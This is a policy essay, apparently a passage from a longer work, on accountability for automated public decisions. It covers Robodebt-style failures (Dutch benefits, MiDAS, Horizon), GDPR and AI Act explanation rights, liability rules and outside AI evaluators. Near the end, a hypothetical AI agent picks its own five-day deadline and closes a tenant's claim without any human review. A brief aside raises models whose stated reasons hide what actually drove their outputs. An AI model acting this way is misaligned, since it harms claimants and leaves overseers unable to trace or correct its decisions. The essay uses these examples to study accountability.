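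An owner could therefore have explained exactly why a family owed the money. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, also warned her superiors in writing that it had wronged the parents who used that agency and should compensate them. They did not follow her advice, and parliament learned of her memo only in 2020. When parents asked for their own files, some received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

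The National Ombudsman also recommended compensation for these parents in August 2017, but he could not force the authority to pay. The Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, could have ended the practice, but it upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. It later acknowledged that it had taken too long to change course. Its approval probably did the most harm, because it gave officials a ready defence. The court might have approved the same repayments even with an honest owner and a complete record.

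A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Prime Minister Mark Rutte was leading a new government within a year of the next election. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. Recognised victims are entitled to at least €30,000, but many waited years for a full assessment of their losses.

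### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The system looked for differences between what claimants and their employers had reported. It sometimes spread a person's earnings over weeks in which they had not worked, much as Robodebt did. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked, and could treat a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty could be four times the supposed overpayment, so someone accused of fraudulently claiming $2,000 might owe $10,000 before interest.

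Until August 2015, MiDAS could make fraud findings without any human involvement. The agency later reviewed 40,195 of these automated cases and found that 85% of the fraud findings were wrong. It also reviewed 22,589 cases in which a person had played some part, and 44% of those findings were wrong. In total, about 44,000 fraud findings were wrong, although some of the people affected may still have been overpaid by mistake. Human involvement may have reduced the error rate, or staff may have handled clearer cases. Either way, it was a weak safeguard.

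MiDAS is the strongest of the four cases for the owner-and-record rule. The agency's director was in charge, and its files revealed the mistakes once somebody looked. A small check would have been enough, because ten automated findings chosen at random would have included eight or nine wrong ones on average. An official who had to sign each finding and attach evidence that the claimant had lied would have found no such evidence in many of the files.

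But the rule would also have had to require someone to read the record. Claimants also needed to know that the agency had accused them. Many found out only when the state took their wages or tax refunds, after the normal 30-day appeal period had ended. This lack of notice probably did the most harm, because it kept cases from reaching judges who could have overturned the agency's decisions.

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings a few months after claimants and a trade union sued in April 2015, and the state reassigned the agency's director in early 2017. The state contested compensation, arguing that claimants had sued too late and could not get damages for a breach of their constitutional rights. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second in 2022. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement in October 2022, nine years after it switched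 the system on.

### Post Office Horizon

Fujitsu's Horizon system calculated how much cash each Post Office branch should hold. If a branch had less, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster who ran it to make up the difference. It could also prosecute subpostmasters itself. Bugs in Horizon made money appear to be missing when it was not. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch, saw one shortfall double while she followed the helpline's instructions. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting, and the Post Office dropped a charge of theft.

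Courts wrongly convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015, and around 10,000 people were eligible for redress by July 2025, according to Payne (2025) in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*. The public inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives as a result. Some 236 people went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. Besides the Post Office's own prosecutions, the Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over benefit fraud. It was still delaying a review of those cases in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

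The owner-and-record rule is hard to apply to Horizon because Horizon was the record. Its entries could be wrong even when they were complete and dated. Fujitsu held the technical logs that might have revealed the errors, and its staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. A subpostmaster had only her branch's figures and her own word that she had not taken the money.

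The Post Office had received clear warnings. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising it, wrote that a Fujitsu engineer who gave evidence in its prosecutions had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office largely stopped bringing such cases but did not tell the people it had already convicted. Clarke also warned it against destroying records after hearing that someone had ordered staff to shred minutes of meetings about Horizon's problems.

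It took a civil lawsuit by 555 subpostmasters to expose the faults. The Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop them from proving their case, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In December 2019 the High Court found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Post Office settled for £58 million, most of which went on legal costs. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more. By June 2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion in redress. A year later, members of Parliament were still urging ministers to clear the remaining claims in one of the redress schemes by the end of 2026, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026).

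The inquiry concluded in its first volume that senior employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors, but left assigning blame to a later volume. Police said at the end of November 2026 that they were focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

Even identifying the right person did not guarantee an explanation. Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's chief lawyer from 2015 to 2019, lives in Australia and refused to give oral evidence to the inquiry. The chairman had no adequate way to compel her, but he could compare her written statement with documents from the time. Computer Weekly reports that the solicitors' regulator has since referred her to a disciplinary tribunal over the refusal. A duty to answer questions after leaving a job has little effect if nobody can enforce it abroad.

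The most harmful gap was the defendants' lack of access to evidence about Horizon's faults. A rule that only required the Post Office and Fujitsu to keep logs would not have given subpostmasters that access.

### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts also made Horizon harder to challenge by presuming that a computer was working correctly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that section 69 of a 1984 act had previously required anyone relying on a computer document to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. Parliament repealed it, and the presumption applied from 2000.

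A defendant can in theory overturn the presumption by showing that the software may have malfunctioned. But as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out, defendants are unlikely to get the evidence they need without access to the system.

It is unclear how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. An article reposted in GoActuary's *On Trusting Technology* states that, to its author's knowledge, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. According to DIGIT, the government instead blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. But a presumption can matter even if nobody mentions it in court, because a defendant whose lawyer thinks she cannot disprove the figures has a strong reason to plead guilty, as Hamilton did.

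Section 69 might not have protected her either. In 1993 Britain's highest court accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working properly, even though the detective was not a computer expert. The Post Office could have met a similar standard by calling its Fujitsu engineer. The defence would still have needed the list of known bugs to test his evidence.

An amendment proposed in the House of Lords in early 2026 would have abolished the presumption and required a court to be satisfied that computer evidence was reliable if the other side reasonably challenged it. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, pointing out that France, Germany and India have stricter requirements and that their criminal courts still function. It also records Baroness Kidron asking how people could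 challenge a computer's output without proper access to the system. Its sponsor withdrew the amendment on 10 March, when the government preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure.

The committee that writes those rules was wary of requiring proof that a computer worked in every case that uses its output. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of such a requirement. The concern is reasonable because so many prosecutions now rely on digital evidence. The committee approved narrower changes, meant to encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting some computer evidence, and sent them to ministers to discuss with the peers who had debated the bill. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), made in June, did not include those changes. Neither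 the bill nor the June rules removed the presumption.

Showing that an AI system worked properly often doesn't settle whether its output was correct. The tenant's tool flags some honest claims even when it works as the vendor intended. If the city prosecuted her for fraud, proof that the software had run normally would be little evidence that she had lied. In its response to the government's consultation, Probable Futures, a research project on AI in law enforcement, argues that prosecutors should have to acknowledge that the errors of probabilistic technology can help to clear a defendant. The tenant's lawyer would therefore need the tool's error rates.

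### What was missing in each case

| Case | Owner | Record | Competent forum | Power to halt | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Ministers and two departments | Extensive, with early legal warnings | A tribunal, but only for individual debts | Ministers, who acted in 2019 under pressure from a court case | Refunds, and compensation in 2020 and 2025 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | The tax authority and its ministers | Officials had it, but parents often could not see it | The Council of State, which approved the practice until 2019 | The authority, ministers and the Council of State | At least €30,000 for each recognised victim |
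| MiDAS | The agency's director | Good enough to reveal the errors | Appeal judges, whom many claimants reached too late or not at all | The agency, which acted in 2015 after a lawsuit | Refunds and a $20 million settlement |
| Horizon | Post Office executives | Partly false, with the technical logs at Fujitsu | Criminal courts that lacked key evidence | The Post Office, for its own prosecutions | Quashed convictions and over £1 billion in redress by June 2025 |

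Defenders of the owner-and-record rule could object that none of these organisations followed it. Having a minister or director in charge is different from naming one person who must answer for each decision. For example, no official had to sign each Robodebt notice or each automated finding in Michigan.

The objection is strongest for MiDAS, where a signature and a proper file could have prevented most of the harm. It is also plausible for Robodebt, since an official who had to defend each debt might have asked whether it was legal. It is weaker for the Netherlands, where officials could cite the highest court in their defence, and for Horizon, where the Post Office already had to justify each prosecution to a criminal court. Named investigators and lawyers prepared the Horizon cases and the court received a record, but the record was misleading and the defendant could not show that it was.

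### Would an owner who expected questions have acted earlier?

Supporters of the rule could reply that it mainly helps prevent failures, because an owner who expects questions should take more care. The British regime for senior bankers relies on this idea. Under a similar regime, an Australian official who left crucial legal advice in draft would have struggled to argue that she had taken reasonable steps.

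The four cases give this reply some support. Michigan stopped its automated findings after claimants sued. Australia abandoned averaging when it was about to lose in the Federal Court, and the Post Office largely stopped prosecuting after its own lawyer told it that its witness was unreliable. All three changed course when they faced, or could expect, questions they would struggle to answer.

But an owner who expects questions can hide the problem. Wilson misled the Ombudsman during the Robodebt investigation, when accountability should have worked. The Post Office stopped prosecuting but kept quiet about its earlier cases. Officials may also avoid creating records that could embarrass them, or leave a damaging document unfinished.

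A simple calculation suggests when an owner would be tempted to do this. Let D be the personal cost to her of admitting a mistake now, C the cost to her if somebody else exposes it later, and p the chance of exposure. If she cares only about her own interests, she will conceal the mistake when

p × C < D

Suppose she has a 20% chance of being exposed if she conceals the mistake, and exposure would mean a loss of 100 units, mainly from losing her job and reputation. Her expected loss from concealment is then 20. In the first month, when the tool has harmed only a few tenants, she might lose 10 by admitting the mistake, so she should admit it. After three years and a thousand wrongful refusals, she might lose 40 by admitting it. Her expected loss from concealment is still about 20, because she can lose her job only once, so she does better by keeping quiet.

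Many officials are more honest than this, and some people in these cases warned their superiors when silence would have been easier. But a city that relies on a named owner should try to find mistakes while they are still easy for her to admit. For example, someone outside her office could pick 50 refusals at random in the tool's first month, phone the claimants and check whether the decisions were right.

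## Who can put the questions, and what can they demand?

Someone who phones 50 tenants may find that the city wrongly refused several of them, but she can't make the city pay them or explain itself. Only a forum with legal rights can do that. It must be able to hear the tenant's case, obtain the evidence, insist on answers and change the decision, and it must know enough to recognise a bad answer. The tribunal that heard the Robodebt cases had no power to stop the scheme, and the courts in the Horizon cases didn't have the evidence they needed.

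Lawmakers have two main ways to help someone facing an opaque system. They can make the organisation explain its decision, or they can let the victim win without proving what happened inside the system. An explanation helps the tenant contest the refusal. The second approach mainly helps people get compensation, which a court can award without finding anyone at fault. European law now contains both, so suppose the tenant's city is in the European Union.

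### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Article 15(1)(h) then entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

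The word "solely" seemed to give companies an easy way to avoid explaining automated decisions. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that predicts whether people will repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it owed no explanation of an automated decision because the bank had made the decision. If the EU's Court of Justice had agreed, the applicant could not have got an explanation from either company, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In December 2023 the court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

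This ruling helps the tenant. Her caseworker found nothing in the file that counted against her, so the city can hardly deny that it drew strongly on the score. Unlike SCHUFA, which ran its own scoring business, the vendor scores claims on the city's behalf. The city would therefore probably owe her the explanation, even though the vendor and the model company hold most of the information.

Her position would be weaker if the caseworker had found a real discrepancy and refused the claim mainly because of it. The decision might then no longer count as automated, even though the score had led the caseworker to look, but the city could at least tell her why it refused the claim.

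### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of what an organisation has to explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

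An Austrian court appointed an expert to say what the agency should disclose. The expert asked for CK's data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check that this information was true, the agency would also have to supply the scores the same calculation had produced in the six months before and the six months after her own.

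The Court of Justice ruled that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The organisation must give it in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because the purpose of the right is to let people contest the decision. The tenant could do nothing with the billions of numbers that make up a language model, and even a complete and accurate log of how the tool processed her claim might not help her see what to dispute.

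She must at least be able to understand which of her data the city used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the ruling, adds that she must be able to understand how the city used them. For profiling cases like CK's, the court suggested one practical method: telling the person how far the result would have changed with different data. The letter that the head of the benefits office drafted earlier does this by reporting that the score usually fell below 60 once the office removed the sentence about her sister.

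The words "actually applied" suggest that the city could not just forward the explanation the model generated for its score. The court also ruled that complexity does not excuse an organisation from explaining.

The court did not say what should happen when nobody can describe the principles a model has learned. A lenient court might accept the letter because it tells the tenant what to dispute. A stricter one might object that the letter describes how the tool reacts to two edits but says that nobody knows why. It might then conclude that the city may not use such a tool for these decisions. The court's suggestion about varying the data supports the lenient reading, but it concerned a credit score, and a language model that reads free text is a harder case.

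### Trade secrets and slow forums

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a company that wants to withhold information on those grounds must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the year of scores that the expert wanted. The Court of Justice also ruled that an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

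This would solve much of the tenant's problem with the vendor. A tribunal could privately read the vendor's instructions to the model and find out whether they treat a change of household as suspicious, without revealing them to competitors.

CK's experience is less encouraging. An Austrian federal court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had broken the law, and the ruling became final. When she tried to enforce it, the responsible authority in Vienna refused, saying the agency had explained enough, although it had told her nothing new since the ruling. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 and sent the case back to Vienna. By then more than five years had passed since she won, which is longer than a tenant who has lost her housing benefit can wait.

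The EU may also amend the GDPR. The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital rules. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, seems to have dropped that change. The member states later agreed a negotiating position, but talks with the European Parliament can't start until Parliament agrees its own (The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Until they reach a deal, the tenant can rely on the existing Article 22.

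### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR protects people whose data an organisation uses, whatever the technology, while the AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems themselves. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, gives as a reason for the law that when nobody can find out why a system made a decision, it is hard to tell whether it unfairly disadvantaged someone who applied for a public benefit. That reason fits the tenant's case. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. An annex to the Act lists many of them, including systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits.

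Four articles bear most directly on whether anyone can answer for a decision.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that automatically logs events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring its use |
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Competent human overseers with the authority and support they need, monitoring, stored logs, and notice to the people affected |
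| 86 | Deployer | An explanation, on request, of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements |

The law requires logs, but *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) prescribes minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched and the people who verified a match. For a benefits tool, the law states only what the logs should be useful for, so a provider might comply without storing the full prompt or the exact version of the model.

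The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. If the tenant's appeal took eighteen months, a city that kept its logs for only six would have deleted them a year before the hearing. The city could hardly argue that six months was suitable when people can appeal its decisions for longer than that.

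Article 26 comes closest to the owner half of the owner-and-record rule, since the city must assign oversight to particular people. The city must also suspend the tool and tell the vendor and the regulator if it has reason to think the tool puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. But the Act doesn't require any of these overseers to answer to the tenant, so the city could appoint a competent person whose name she never learns.

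### Article 86 and decisions with a human in the loop

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions that are not solely automated, so it would help a tenant whose caseworker had considered the score along with other evidence.

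But it requires less information about the model. The city would have to explain the tool's role and the basis for its decision, which it can do without knowing why the model gave a score of 75. In the tenant's case, an honest answer would be that the tool rated the claim as suspect and the city based its decision only on that rating.

The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by a European federation of consumer groups, takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right does. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues for the same reason that Article 86 may have limited practical effect. Article 86 may matter more than that suggests, because many organisations have a person make the final decision, and some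 of those people do more than follow the score.

BEUC wants the explanation to contain enough information for someone to notice a breach of the Act, such as a lack of real human oversight, and complain to the regulator. It also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, which would help people who don't suspect that a machine was involved. Both are proposals for official guidelines, not existing duties.

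### Did the delay also move Article 86?

Most of these duties are not yet in effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before they were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The main reasons it gives are that technical standards were late and that many countries had not yet set up their regulators. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex, such as benefits, hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Other parts of the Act stayed on schedule (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

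Formally, Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The regulation postponed only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 12, 14 and 26. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so the postponement does not cover it.

In practice, the tenant cannot use Article 86 yet. It covers decisions that use high-risk systems, and the article that makes a system high-risk is among those postponed. While the change was still a proposal, the European Commission said in slides included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) that Article 86 may already apply but has no practical effect, because no system yet counts as high-risk. The final regulation has the same structure, so the reasoning still holds.

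She may have to wait even longer. A system already in use before the new date is generally exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly. If it is meant for public authorities, its provider and deployer have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A city that bought its tool in 2026 and didn't significantly change its design could avoid these duties for almost four years. Replacing the underlying language model might count as a significant change, and regulators will probably have to decide many such cases.

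### Who can investigate on the tenant's behalf?

The tenant could not learn from even a good explanation of one refusal whether the tool treats other people the same way, but an authority with powers to investigate can find out. Data protection authorities can already demand any information they need from the city and the vendor. Under the AI Act, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can ask the national AI regulator for documents, and the regulator must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary.

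The European Parliament and Council of the EU also gave stronger powers to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The office can order companies to explain their systems, give it access to them and preserve data. It can also bring in outside experts and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse. But it has exclusive responsibility mainly for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems built into very large online platforms. The vendor in the tenant's case rents its model from another company, so her complaint would go to a national regulator, which may have far fewer specialists.

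### How a victim can win without an explanation

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, takes the other approach. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

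Suppose the software in an insulin pump gives a patient too much insulin and she ends up in hospital. She still has to prove that the pump was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. Under the 1985 directive, she might have needed an expert to work out from the outside what the software had done. The new directive makes her case easier to prove in several ways.

First, she can ask for evidence. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it has, such as the pump's logs and the reports of other overdoses, and to present it in an understandable form. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

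If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the pump was defective. It must also presume this if the pump didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if such defects typically cause that kind of harm.

Even with all the documents, the patient may be unable to prove her case. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, and the court will presume it. One example in the directive is a person who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with logs showing that the pump gave the right dose and that a nurse entered the wrong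 weight.

These rules give manufacturers a strong incentive to keep records, though they don't specify what the records must contain. A manufacturer that can't reconstruct what its product did will struggle to rebut a presumption against it. Under the British regime for senior managers, by contrast, being unable to reconstruct what happened may protect the manager.

Under this approach, a company may have to pay for an injury that its product did not cause, because it cannot prove otherwise. The directive limits this risk by requiring the patient to show that her claim is plausible, and then that the defect or the causal link is likely. Companies also choose whether to sell products they cannot explain, and are better able than patients to test and insure them.

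### The losses that the directive leaves out

The tenant would get little from this directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own. Someone wrongly denied a loan, a job or a benefit by an AI system therefore can't use it to claim for the financial loss. If the refusal led to an eviction that made the tenant seriously ill, she might argue that the scoring tool had injured her. But she would have to persuade a court that the tool was unsafe in the way a faulty pump is, and few lawyers would want to rely on that argument.

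In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that could have filled part of this gap. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, which can include discrimination claims. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's output. The tenant would still have needed to prove fault and find a national rule that compensated her loss. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

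It is unclear whether software supplied without a physical object counts as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, Britain's law on defective products. The Law Commission is reviewing this area of law and opened a consultation in October 2026.

A lawmaker could apply the directive's idea to public benefits. If the score were the only evidence against a claim, the tribunal would presume that the refusal was wrong unless the city produced other evidence. In the earlier example, 198 of the 278 claims the tool flagged were honest. If the city refused all 278 on the score alone and everyone appealed, the presumption would give the right result in 198 cases, or about 71%, compared with 29% if the tribunal always trusted the tool. The city could improve on this by checking the claims and bringing evidence about the false ones. Robodebt instead put the burden of proof on the claimant.

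### The rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of an automated decision, but lenders have had to give reasons for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score, and the reasons must describe factors it actually considered. A lender that uses an opaque model therefore needs a reliable way to find out which factors mattered. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also gives people the right to know when a lender, landlord or employer has relied on a report from a credit or background-check company, so that they can dispute errors in it.

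Other rules depend on the place and the kind of decision. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal. California's civil rights regulations require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, compared with the European minimum of six months for logs. From January 2027, the state's privacy regulations will also apply to businesses that use technology to replace or largely replace human judgement in decisions about housing, credit, work or health care. These businesses will have to explain the technology's logic and the outcome to people who ask. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, with a right to reasons and an appeal, but its legislature postponed it before it took effect.

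Most of these laws bind companies. An American tenant who has a dispute with a public agency would rely more on administrative law. Under the federal rent voucher programme for low-income tenants, a local housing agency that turns down an applicant must briefly state its reasons. The applicant can then ask for a review by someone who neither made the decision nor works under the person who did. The rule doesn't mention AI, but an agency that wrote only "high risk score" would struggle to defend that as a reason.

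The constitutional right to due process can also limit the use of secret scores. Houston's school district used software from the company SAS to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and could dismiss them over the ratings. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, and teachers could not check their scores. In 2017 a federal judge allowed their due process claim to go to trial. He reasoned that SAS could keep its secret, but that if secrecy made a fair procedure impossible, the district should be stopped from using the scores to dismiss teachers. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

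A public body that cannot give people a fair chance to contest a score has to stop relying on it, so nobody has to settle how much the vendor must reveal. The tenant's case is somewhat weaker than the teachers' because American courts give more protection to people who already have a job or benefit than to people applying for one.

### Can the forum judge the answer?

Rights to information are of little use if nobody who receives the information can evaluate it. In *Transparent to Whom?* (2019), Jakko Kemper and Daan Kolkman argue that calls for open algorithms neglect the question of who will examine them. They conclude that holding an algorithm to account requires a critical audience, one able and willing to engage with how it works and to challenge it.

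The authority in Vienna was a poor audience in this sense because it accepted the agency's explanation even though a final ruling had already found that explanation inadequate. The administrative court did better because it appointed an expert who could identify the missing information.

CK needed a short explanation in plain language rather than the expert's list, but someone checking whether that explanation was true might well need the formula and other people's scores. The tenant's city should therefore prepare two accounts of the same decision. The tenant needs a letter she can use, and the tribunal needs a technical file so that it doesn't have to take the city's word for the reruns.

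A tribunal judge doesn't need technical training to ask what evidence the city had against the tenant besides the score, which is the most important question. The next questions are harder, such as how many of the flagged claims were honest and whether a rerun used the same version of the model. Several tribunals could share an adviser to prepare a list of such questions and run the tests.

Sharing would also make testing affordable. Suppose an independent test of the tool costs €30,000. No tribunal would spend that on one tenant's rent, but spread over the 198 honest people the tool flagged, the cost is about €152 each. The tribunal would need the power to order such a test and to apply the findings to people who had not appealed.

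Questioning a system takes willingness as well as skill. Most people never appeal, and those who do usually want their money rather than an inquiry into the software. A tenants' association has more reason to look for a pattern across cases, and the GDPR lets non-profit groups that defend data rights bring complaints on people's behalf. Either kind of group still needs data from many claimants and someone who can analyse it.

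### Evaluators inside the AI companies

The outsiders most skilled at examining language models work for a few specialist testing organisations. In autumn 2026 two leading AI companies gave some of these outsiders unusually close access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, would have access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

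OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Both arrangements improve on a company's own description of its models, because skilled outsiders can look for evidence the company did not choose to present. If an evaluator finds that a model's stated reasons often don't reveal what influenced it, any tribunal can use that finding to question a city that relies on such reasons.

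However, the evaluators have less power than the comparison with bank examiners suggests. Examiners have legal powers and report to an authority that can punish the bank. The evaluators have access only because the company agreed to it, and the only penalty they can impose is bad publicity. The agreed scope may leave out a question that later proves important, and readers cannot easily tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing. Anthropic's other evaluators also have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

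None of these evaluators will examine the tenant's claim. They study what a model can do and how it tends to behave, but the decision to refuse her also depended on the vendor's instructions, the city's threshold and a caseworker who did not trust her own reading of the file. A city auditor with similar access to the vendor's systems would help the tenant more, and the city could insist on that access before signing the contract.

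## Does answerability hold for AI agents that act on their own?

An auditor could examine the tenant's refusal because it rested on one score and one decision. Suppose the city later replaces the scoring tool with an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little human direction. The head of the benefits office tells it to clear the backlog of housing claims and prevent overpayments. The agent opens the tenant's claim and has one sub-agent check the council-tax register and another email her landlord. The register still lists her sister, and the email goes to the landlord's junk folder. After five days without a reply, the agent closes the claim as unverified.

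Nobody at the city decided to refuse the tenant, and it is hard to say which step led to the refusal. The agent chose the five-day limit itself, the register was out of date, and the landlord never saw the question. The head of the office will probably hear about it only if she complains.

In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that AI agents break three assumptions behind the usual way of finding fault: that humans act, that they make decisions one after another, and that others can trace what caused what. They also object to how people use the word "autonomous". Engineers mean that a system runs without a prompt at every step, while Kantian philosophers mean that a person can adopt moral principles for herself. A company that blames a failure on its agent's autonomy draws attention away from the people who set the goal, granted the permissions and deployed the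 agent.

The number of steps also makes it impractical to give each one an owner. If the agent takes 40 steps per claim, 10,000 claims involve 400,000 steps. Even if it gets 99% of them right, and mistakes are independent, the chance that a claim contains no mistake is

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

so about a third of claims contain at least one. Nobody could sign off every step, but the head of the office could own the delegation: the goal she set, the tools she let the agent use, and the points at which it had to stop and ask. She did decide that an agent could close a claim without anyone looking at it, and a tribunal can ask her why.

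### The claim that some arrangements leave nobody to answer

This solution requires a person the tribunal can find. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions contain nobody who could answer, however hard anyone tries. They call this constitutive unaccountability. Earlier writers mostly treated problems such as many hands as obstacles that better standards or audits could remove.

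They based their list of conditions on two sources. A database search for work on AI and unaccountability returned 472 results, and after screening these and following up citations, they kept 15 papers. They then reread 27 interviews they had conducted with AI professionals for another project, 13 of them with technical professionals, seven with legal professionals and seven with people who had a broader social perspective. They arrived at 20 conditions in nine categories and turned each condition into a diagnostic question.

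They applied the questions to OpenClaw, open-source software that people can run as a personal agent on their own computers. The last column shows how many conditions they found.

| Category | An example of what the questions ask | Found in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Is it clear which organisation is accountable when several take part? | 4 of 4 |
| Sanction incapacity | Can anyone hold the actor legally accountable? | 3 of 3 |
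| Regulatory gap | Do the people who build or run the system engage with the standards that apply? | 2 of 2 |
| Systemic ambiguity | Can anyone trace a bad outcome to a decision, data source or person? | 2 of 2 |
| Moral incapacity | Can the system understand or learn from consequences? | 1 of 1 |
| Temporal rationalisation | Can human oversight keep up with the system? | 2 of 2 |
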